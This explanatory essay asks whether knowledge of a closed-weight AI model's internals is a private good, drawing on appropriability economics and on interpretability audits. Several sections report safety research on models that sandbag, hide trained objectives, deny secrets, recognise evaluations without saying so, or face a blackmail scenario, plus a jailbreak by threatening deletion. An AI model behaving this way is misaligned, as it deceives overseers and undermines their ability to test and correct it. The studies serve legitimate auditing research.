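# Is understanding a closed-weight AI model a private good? Who can capture the value of knowledge about model internals

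## What would make knowledge of a model's internals a private good?

An AI language model is a long calculation. Its *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, often many billions of them. Together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), they determine what the model computes. When a user types a question, the model converts the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to produce a reply. Researchers call the intermediate numbers *activations*, and these change with every input even though the weights do not.

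Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its weights and activations, so it requires the weights or the cooperation of someone who has them. Many developers keep their weights secret. Only the developer and its chosen partners have the weights of a *closed-weight* model, such as Anthropic's Claude. Everyone else uses it through a product or an API, a programming interface that takes in and returns text. Anyone can download, run and inspect an *open-weight* model, such as those in Meta's Llama series. Users of a closed model have *black-box* access, which means they see only its inputs and outputs. *White-box* access also includes activations, weights or gradients, which measure how the output would shift if one of the internal numbers changed slightly.

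The developer of a closed model is therefore normally the only party that can look inside it. Economists use the term *appropriability* for the degree to which whoever produces knowledge can capture the value it creates. Their work on it gives several reasons to doubt that owning a model determines who profits from understanding it.

### What researchers look for inside a model

The activations at any one layer form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point *x* in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *feature* is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in that space, that represents a recognisable concept, such as French text or a bug in computer code. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.

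To test whether a model's activations encode some property, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations *x*. The simplest kind learns a list of numbers *w* and a number *b*, and predicts that the property is present when *w·x + b* is above zero. A *sparse autoencoder* does not require researchers to name the property beforehand. It is a second network, trained to approximate each *x* as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, *x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where almost all the *f*'s are zero. Many of the entries correspond to features. Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a direction, called a *steering vector*, to its activations while it runs.

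Each of these tools consists of numbers fitted to one model. Another model may have activation lists of a different length. Even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one list has no fixed relation to the 500th number in the other, so a probe fitted to one model can't be reused on another.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it. These two properties define four kinds of good. A loaf of bread is rival and excludable, which makes it what economists call a private good. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because they are rival but it is hard to keep people from catching them. An encrypted television broadcast is a club good, because it is excludable but one more viewer takes nothing from the rest. A lighthouse beam is a public good, because it is neither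 rival nor excludable.

Knowledge is always nonrival, even when it is secret. Suppose a developer discovers how its model stores facts and keeps this secret. If a competitor found out, the developer might lose money because it would no longer have an advantage, but it would still know as much as before. Knowledge about a model therefore cannot strictly be a private good, as a loaf of bread is, because private goods are rival. Applied to knowledge, "private good" can only mean a good that is excludable but nonrival, which is a club good, often with a single member.

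Controlling a model's weights is different from controlling a finding about them. The developer guards the weights file with security measures and contracts, and whoever controls the file decides who can make new measurements on the model. That control doesn't extend to a finding that has been published in a blog post or that an engineer remembers after changing jobs. A finding can also become common knowledge without a leak if somebody else makes the same discovery on a different model. Conversely, a company can download an open-weight model, discover something useful in it and keep the finding secret.

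### Methods, general findings and model-specific readings

How much that last point matters depends on what the knowledge is about. In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot can tell a safety test from ordinary use. Its researchers devise a procedure for training a probe on pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is obviously a test. This procedure is a *method*, a technique for studying a model's internals. They run it on their own model, find a direction at layer 40 that represents "this is a test", and see that it was active in 12% of last month's safety tests. The 12% figure is a *model-specific reading*, a fact about one model. The probe belongs in the same category because it is fitted to that model. Later the researchers repeat the work on six other models and conclude that large chatbots represent "this is a test" along a single direction. This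 conclusion is a *general finding*, a claim that holds for many models.

Once a method is written down, anyone can apply it to whatever model they have. A general finding can be discovered from any model it is true of, including open-weight ones. A reading is better protected, because only a holder of the weights can produce it and hardly anyone else has a use for it. The second reason doesn't always hold, since a regulator or a customer would have no use for the probe but might be very interested in the 12% figure.

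Whether a reading of one model is also a general finding is an empirical question. Under the *universality* hypothesis, separately trained models develop the same features and circuits. If that is true, a reading of one model is a good guess about another.

### The argument from Nelson and Arrow

The classic economic argument comes from Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. A firm pays for research when it expects its own return to cover the cost, so it ignores *spillovers*, the benefits that go to parties who did not pay. More basic research has more of its uses in other firms and industries, so the firm ignores a larger share of the benefit. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalls the 1959 paper as arguing that basic research generally belongs in universities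 and public laboratories, because they are more inclined to make their results fully public.

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that, because information costs very little to pass on, it is best for society if everyone who can use it gets it free. But a firm that expects to give its results away has no reason to pay for producing them. Charging for the results restores the incentive but shuts out some users.

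Charging for information is hard in any case. Without legal protection, the first buyer can copy it at little or no cost and undercut the seller. Buyers also face what Arrow called a fundamental paradox about information: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". Suppose one AI developer offers to sell another a method for detecting when a model is lying. The buyer will want to know how it works before paying, but the seller can't explain it fully without giving the method away, and a vague explanation won't show the buyer what it is worth. Arrow expected buyers to judge by what that type of information had been worth in the past, and so to buy the wrong amounts of it.

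The owner can instead keep the information secret and use it alone. Arrow thought this wasteful for society and possibly of little benefit to the owner, since others may be better placed to use the information. The secrecy also does not last, because using the information in production reveals at least part of it, and staff who change employers take it with them.

Arrow's illustration of the limits of property rights fits the study of AI models rather well. In it, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. A perfect system of rights would charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, the next inventor who reads about the result and decides to test chemically related metals, and everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent office could track all of these uses. In the AI case, the metal is a language model, heat resistance is a feature, and the next inventor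 is a researcher at a rival firm who looks for the same feature in the rival's own model. The first developer has then funded the rival's best lead, even though its own weights never left its servers.

Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy would underinvest in research because research is risky, firms can capture only part of its value, and information yields increasing returns in use. He expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, which serves mainly as an input to other research. A firm can profit from basic research only if it can stop others from using the results, but doing so makes everyone's research less efficient.

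### How firms hold on to the returns

Firms still invest in research, so they must have ways of keeping some of the proceeds. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, asks why the profits from an invention so often go to someone other than the inventor. Winter, in *The Logic of Appropriability*, credits the 1986 article with changing how a great many readers saw the subject. One of Teece's cases is the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, and later entrants took over the market.

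Whether knowledge of a model's internals is a private good depends largely on what Teece calls the appropriability regime, meaning the nature of the technology and the strength of its legal protection. His example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and his example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, an optimisation procedure that anyone can follow once they have read it. Secrecy works only where a firm can put its product before the public and still hide the underlying technology. A closed model sold through an API meets that condition unusually well, and secrecy also protects readings of its internals that the developer uses only in-house. A published interpretability method is much closer to the simplex algorithm. Unwritten know-how falls somewhere between the two. Teece notes that tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless its holder can demonstrate it, so if training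 a sparse autoencoder properly on a very large model takes tricks that nobody has written down, those tricks will spread more slowly than the published method.

*Lead time* is the profit a firm makes before other firms catch up. It may be enough reward for a reading, since a reading loses most of its use once the developer retires the model. A developer with a new method can count on some months of sole use, even if it expects the idea to spread.

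*Complementary assets* are the other things a firm needs to make money from an innovation, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service. Teece separates generic assets, which anyone can buy, from specialised ones, where either the innovation or the asset depends on the other, and cospecialised ones, where each depends on the other. A probe depends entirely on the weights it was fitted to, but the model runs without the probe. The weights are therefore a specialised asset for the probe, and whoever owns them captures its value even if the way to build one is public. Applying a method takes computing power, skilled staff and a model worth studying, which several developers have. A small laboratory with a good idea could therefore end up like EMI, because the largest gains from its method may go to whichever company has the most widely used model.

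*Patents* are the legal remedy, but Teece thinks they work poorly outside chemicals and simple mechanical inventions. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but by 2006 he thought this a plain mistake. American law bars patents on natural phenomena, but the line between natural and man-made is blurry. Nelson's examples are an early twentieth-century court decision that accepted purified adrenaline as a human creation, and later patents on isolated genes. In 2013, however, the US Supreme Court ruled that isolated but naturally occurring DNA is a product of nature and cannot be patented. A feature in a trained network would raise the same question, because the network is entirely man-made but nobody designed the feature. Nelson thought patents on basic findings were bad for progress, because they let one party decide who may work with the science.

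### A worked example

A numerical example shows the effect on research choices. Five developers each have a closed model, and one of them is considering a study that costs 10. The study would produce a method worth 4 to each of the five, and findings about the developer's own model worth 8 to that developer alone. The method would spread to the other four, who would use it for free.

| Study (cost 10) | Gain to the developer that pays | Gain to the other four | Total gain | Does it pay? |
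|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method and reading | 4 + 8 = 12 | 16 | 28 | Yes |
| Method only | 4 | 16 | 20 | No |
| Better reading, no method | 13 | 0 | 13 | Yes |

The developer will fund the first study, although it collects only 12 of the 28 in value that the study creates. The second study would create twice its cost in value, but no developer will fund it alone, because each would spend 10 to gain 4. If the developer can afford only one study, it will choose the third over the first because it gains 13 instead of 12, which leaves the five developers together 15 worse off than if it had chosen the first.

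Suppose there are *n* developers, and a study costs *c* and produces a method worth *v* to each of them and a reading worth *r* to the study's owner. The study is worthwhile for its owner when *v + r > c* and for the group when *nv + r > c*. The difference, *(n − 1)v*, is the method's value to the other developers. A general finding that is useful to every developer counts in the same way as a method. We would therefore expect firms to favour model-specific work, and to do general work mostly when it comes with a reading they want. Whether AI developers actually behave this way is an empirical question.

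Several of the prediction's assumptions are shaky. The example leaves out licensing, which makes it too pessimistic. If the owner of the method-only study could charge each of the other four 2, half of what the method is worth to them, the owner's gain would rise to 12, more than the study's cost of 10. Arrow's paradox is the reason to doubt that such a market exists. The five could also split the cost at 2 each, leaving each with a net gain of 2, though each would gain more by letting the other four pay.

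The example also assumes that a rival's gain doesn't hurt the owner. Suppose each rival that adopts the method takes 1 from the owner's profits. The first study then brings its owner 8, which no longer covers the cost, unless the owner can keep the method secret and earn the full 12. Secrecy can therefore make a study worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be, but the five together would have gained 24 if all of them had used the method.

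A merger of all five would remove the spillover, since the merged firm would collect the full 20 from the method. But Arrow argued that a monopolist has less incentive to invent, though he conceded that it may find it easier to keep what it learns. If an invention cuts costs drastically, an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can earn the full monopoly profit *P′*. A firm that already has a monopoly, and already earns *P*, gains only *P′ − P*.

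The example leaves out other motives. A developer may publish to attract researchers, to reassure regulators, or because its staff think the work makes AI safer. It may also need to do general research to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use technology that others have developed. Firms in other industries do pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises a 1990 article in which the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why.

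### What surveys of industry found

The worked example assumes that methods spread instantly and cost nothing to adopt. Surveys of other industries give some idea of how far this is from true. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business, all at American manufacturers with publicly traded securities. The managers rated how effective each means of protecting an innovation typically was in their industry, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

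| Means of protection (mean score in Levin and colleagues) | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to secure royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Respondents rated patents poorly in nearly every industry. Drugs were the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most respondents thought product patents strictly better than every alternative. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a molecule is easy to identify, which makes infringement easy to prove. A model's features and circuits are far less clearly defined than molecules.

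Secrecy scores higher in the process column than in the product column because customers can take a product apart, while a process stays inside the factory. A developer's interpretability work on its own model is much more like a process. Being hidden from outsiders would also weaken a patent on an interpretability method, since a rival could run the method on its own closed model without outsiders seeing.

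Managers in the survey rated independent research highest, at 4.76, among the ways firms learn about rivals' new processes. Reverse engineering and publications or technical meetings scored 4.07 each, and hiring the innovator's researchers scored 4.02. Independent research is the only one of these channels that secrecy cannot block, which makes it harder to keep a general finding private.

Copying still took money and time, however. For a typical unpatented process, the median estimate of the cost of duplication was 51 to 75% of what the innovator had spent in 58 of 127 industries, and 26 to 50% in another 43. In most industries, duplication took between six months and three years. Arrow's "little or no cost" describes copying a document better than it describes getting a method to work. In the worked example, a rival would not spend 5, half the original cost of 10, to acquire a method worth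 4, so there would be no spillover. The size of the spillover therefore depends a good deal on whether the developer publishes the method or merely fails to hide it.

Secrecy fared better in a second survey, from 1994. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) used answers from 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing, which were asked what percentage of their recent innovations each mechanism had effectively protected. Secrecy and lead time scored highest for products, at just over 50% each, and secrecy alone scored highest for processes. Patents scored lowest for both. The laboratories' most common reason for not applying for a patent was that competitors could legally invent around it, while 24% said their most important reason was that an application discloses too much.

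To compare the two surveys, Cohen and colleagues restricted their own sample to large firms and matched 33 industries. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the earlier survey, but in 24 of them in 1994. They do not know why its ranking rose. The two questionnaires used different scales, and Japanese managers who answered the 1994 questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major mechanisms, so the 1994 result may not hold generally.

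Edwin Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found longer lags in citations. The most common lag before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The two studies differ partly because Mansfield measured when rivals learned about something, whereas a citation appears only after somebody has built on it and published.

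Spillovers may also benefit the industry. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (Cohen and Walsh, 2000) uses the 1994 survey data for 54 industries to separate how well firms protect their profits from how much information passes between rivals. It measures that flow by the share of respondents who said that information from rivals had suggested new research projects. Better protection was associated with more research spending relative to sales, as Arrow would expect. Larger information flows were too, after controlling for the harm they do to protection. Effective secrecy reduced these flows. If AI research works the same way, a developer that hides its methods protects its own return but also reduces the supply of ideas that the whole field, including the developer, depends on.

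None of these figures can be applied directly to AI. They are mostly decades-old opinions of manufacturing managers about what was typical in their industry, and the 1987 study left out small start-ups that had no traded securities. The pattern might still apply, since patents were weak and being early was valuable in industries from food processing to semiconductors. But it concerns methods far more than readings, because both surveys covered innovations, meaning new products and processes that a rival might want to copy. The nearest thing in manufacturing to a model-specific reading is an engineer's knowledge of the quirks of one furnace, which no rival would want to copy.

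## What can a developer learn from its own weights that outsiders cannot?

What people can learn about a language model depends on which of its numbers they can see. Most users of a closed model see only the text it produces, while its developer can see all of these numbers.

### The levels of access

Researchers can learn a good deal from text outputs alone, because anyone who can query a model can run experiments on it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. When asked to explain a script, the model wrote in 26 of 30 responses that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11. After an AI agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. This showed, without anyone looking inside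 the model, that the parameter names had caused the error.

Text outputs can't show which part of a model produced a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a user who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot by threatening to delete it. A tester can discover that the threat works, but won't learn which components failed or how to repair them.

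*Output probabilities* are one level up. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why researchers want these numbers with a story about Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's physical common sense, researchers can check whether it gives "leaves", which is unusual but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible. The text output contains only the word the model chose, which may be neither.

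Some APIs report the probability of the text a model produces. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now several generations old, whose provider lets users look up the probability of tokens they choose. Outside researchers have still inferred a few facts about the architecture of closed models from API outputs.

Researchers can search a model's activations for information that it uses but does not express. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model to give advice suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. During some of these denials, the model's activations contained strong signals for "female". Cywiński and colleagues note that even outside auditors who test closed models before release generally have only black-box access, unless the developer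 makes a special arrangement.

A model can also represent something in its activations without using it. *Gradients* help researchers find out what drives an answer. Let Δ(x) be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" on an input x. If a researcher changes the input numbers by a small amount ε, Δ changes by roughly ε·∇Δ(x), where ∇Δ(x) is the gradient. One calculation gives the gradient for every input number, so the researcher can estimate which parts of a prompt pushed the model towards "yes" without editing them one by one. Computing gradients means running the calculation backwards through the weights, which normally only the developer and its partners can do for a closed model.

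Anyone with the full *weights* can obtain everything described so far. They can also train the model further, add steering vectors to it and copy it. Some of the most powerful interpretability tools start as copies of the model they are used to explain.

A developer knows much that isn't in the weights, because it also has earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data and its customers' usage records. People who download an open-weight model usually get neither the training data nor the checkpoints, though a few models, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with both.

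A developer can compare checkpoints from different stages of training, which an outsider with only the final model cannot do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in early 2026, describes using this comparison to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model had started to sandbag partway through training, its scores might have fallen from one checkpoint to the next. Scores dropped clearly on eight of about 200 tasks. On three of the eight, the later checkpoints simply refused more often. Anthropic could not fully explain the drops on two others, but thought harmless variation was the most likely cause. It also acknowledged that this kind of check could miss subtle sandbagging.

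### What Anthropic has found inside Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The extraction showed that the technique worked on a large closed model, but someone still had to work out what each feature stood for, usually by reading the passages that activated it most.

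*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a newer tool, developed at Anthropic, that translates activations directly into English. It uses two extra copies of the model under study, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor.

The researchers take an activation *h* from one layer of the original model and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt where a word would normally go. The verbaliser then generates an explanation *z*, a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor receives only *z* and produces a list of numbers, *ĥ*, as an estimate of *h*. Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If the explanation leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor can't recover it and the error goes up.

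The copies can't do this at first, because the verbaliser has not been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The team therefore began by having another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many text snippets. The verbaliser learned to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for explanations that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation with little error, while the reconstructor learned to make better guesses from those explanations. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing from drifting into a private code.

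Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h* is an activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, *h̄* is the average activation, and E averages over many examples. A reconstructor that always guessed *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the mean squared error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing *h̄*.

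Only Anthropic can build this tool for Claude, because both copies start from Claude's own weights. Outsiders can build it for other models, because the team released the code and trained versions for several open-weight models.

The tool had already helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the tool's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An outsider could have documented the switching and even ruled out vodka as the cause, since the model still replied in Russian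 when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". But confirming the actual cause required training data that only Anthropic had.

The same audit looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. A safety test is much less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% on ordinary conversations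 from claude.ai, a comparison that only a company with usage records can make.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the model recognised a test. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Here the explanations flagged fewer responses than the model's own writing did, counting the responses in which it openly wrote that it might be in a test. Yet the system card reports very high rates of unspoken awareness on the same evaluation, using an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The measured rate seems to depend heavily on the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their figures only to compare conditions, and those comparisons are more convincing. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate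 fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Anthropic also tested whether these representations affect behaviour. It recorded the model's activations on a prompt describing the assistant as undergoing testing and on one describing an ordinary conversation, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it ran. In automated audits, this made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. On the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests two possible explanations for the audit results. The usual tests may make the model look somewhat safer than it would be in real use, or suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would operate in real use as well. An outsider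 running the same audits could not have made this comparison without access to the model's activations.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the English explanations, which often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the more basic objection that accurate reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, as a number plate identifies a car, not that it describes what the activation does.

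Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the meaning of the explanations matters. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, whereas it would have done more damage if the explanations were a code. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded Claude for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. This supports some explanations, though not every sentence in them, and the researchers treat an explanation as a lead to check by other means.

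### How much does looking inside add?

A developer might have found many of the same things by watching its model's behaviour. Researchers compare the two approaches using auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and see who can find it.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues first trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success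 at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, so the result is as much evidence for the value of data as for the value of examining a model's internals.

People can play such a game only once because they then know the answer, so later versions use AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the same target without its training data. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time, while those without one did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest advantage for inside access in any of these comparisons, though even the agents with the autoencoder usually failed. When agents could search the early training documents, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them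 no further help.

AuditBench, a collection of 56 altered models, produced less favourable results. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses after each attempt.

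| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Inside access? | Success rate in Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Many unformatted texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the auditor starts and the model finishes | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Steering vector meant to increase honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

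In the first three rows, a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Interpretability tools helped on some models. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the interpretability tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

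Cywiński and colleagues got a similar result with their secret-keeping models. Interpretability tools consistently helped the auditor, but the best technique in all three settings was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it.

Some black-box techniques in these studies require access that the public doesn't have, though. An ordinary chatbot user can't write the start of the model's reply, remove the chat formatting or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues describe some of these options as non-standard. A developer can always do these things with its own model, so a black-box technique that beats an interpretability tool may still be available only to insiders.

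*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) examines when inside access helps. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car, by following a hidden rule that used up to four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some models were also trained to explain their rule correctly, some to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the others.

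When the model's explanations were true, asking it worked at least as well as every interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think this is because most of the tools mainly picked up facts in the prompt, such as the car's colour and price, while gradients picked up which of those facts affected the decision.

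They also prove a limit on what any inside tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new input *X*, *D* the decisions the auditor has already seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the tool's output. Adding *W* can raise the auditor's accuracy in predicting *Y* by at most √(½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)), where I is the information *W* gives about *Y* beyond what the auditor could already get from *D*, *V* and *X*. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already determines every decision, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. Inside access is therefore most valuable in the cases that should worry an auditor most, where the model's explanation is wrong or missing.

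Human auditors with interpretability tools have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which the auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

### Do altered models resemble real ones?

All of these games use models that somebody altered on purpose, and a planted flaw may not look like one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily readable part of its activations. This may make interpretability tools look better than they are.

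Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, such as the randomNum mistake. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone, either for the two models in the main experiment or for agents from three different developers. Two of the four researchers, Ong and Kantamneni, had also led the natural language autoencoder paper, so a bias against the tool is unlikely. One problem was that the tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's explanations explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect behaviour.

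This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain everyday behaviour, but it doesn't cover everything a developer can do. The agents were allowed to read activations but not change them, because an agent that could change them might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Anthropic's steering experiments on Opus 4.6 did change activations.

Altered models can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the usual ways of planting a behaviour often damage the rest of the model. For instance, a sample of 80 Pando models kept only about 86% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality. The paper also tested the *logit lens*, a tool that converts activations from the middle of a model directly into words, on a separate set of 19 altered models. The tool uncovered the planted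 behaviour more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't show that the damage caused the tool to fail, but a developer studying an undamaged commercial model might learn more from the logit lens than some of these games suggest.

The evidence so far suggests that examining its own model's internals helps a developer find out what the model does less than exclusive access might imply. It is more useful for finding out why the model does it, and more useful still when combined with training data. Tools may also improve, as the natural language autoencoder succeeded in the same game where the sparse autoencoder failed.

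### Are closed models fit for research at all?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research that aims to draw general conclusions about how language models behave or why. Their argument applies to behavioural studies as well as interpretability.

Outsiders also can't rely on a product's name to identify a fixed model, because providers update their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and the two versions' scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the measurement. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem.

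Michaelov and colleagues call another difficulty the credit assignment problem. A chatbot is a language model surrounded by other software, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If a closed chatbot beats an open-weight model at arithmetic, the language model inside it may be better, or it may just have a calculator. Outside researchers can't tell which. Finally, they lack the probabilities and activations that many studies need, which Michaelov and colleagues call the information restriction problem.

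Downloading an open-weight model avoids most of these problems, because the copy stays the same and runs without the surrounding software. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that studying internal mechanisms is impossible on a closed model and only sometimes possible on an open-weight one, because questions about how training shaped a model may require its training data or checkpoints.

One objection is that closed models matter most, because hundreds of millions of people use them and they are often the most capable. Michaelov and colleagues accept the point about use. They think researchers who study the effects of AI on people should generally study the systems people actually use, and that a single harmful output is worth reporting even if nobody can reproduce it. But they don't think reported performance alone is a reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't reliably compare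 its performance with an open model's.

That answer seems too strong. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that closed models can produce solutions anyone can check, such as mathematical proofs. If a closed model proves a theorem that no open-weight model has proved, it has shown an ability that researchers may not be able to find in any model they can open. They can still study open-weight models, but those may lack the mechanism they are interested in. This is a drawback of avoiding the three problems, but it doesn't remove them.

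A developer studying its own model avoids these problems because it knows which version ran, what instructions the model received and what the activations were, but readers of its research still face them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude's choice of even numbers in the reward experiment depended on small details of the prompt and on the exact settings used to generate text. They apparently could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's own public API.

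## Do different models develop the same internal structure?

Suppose Anthropic publishes a circuit it found in Claude. If Google's Gemini contains the same circuit, the publication saves Google's researchers much of the work of finding it, and academics can look for it in open-weight models too. If Gemini works differently inside, Google learns little it can use. The more alike models are, the more often a finding about one applies to others, and the larger the spillover from publishing it.

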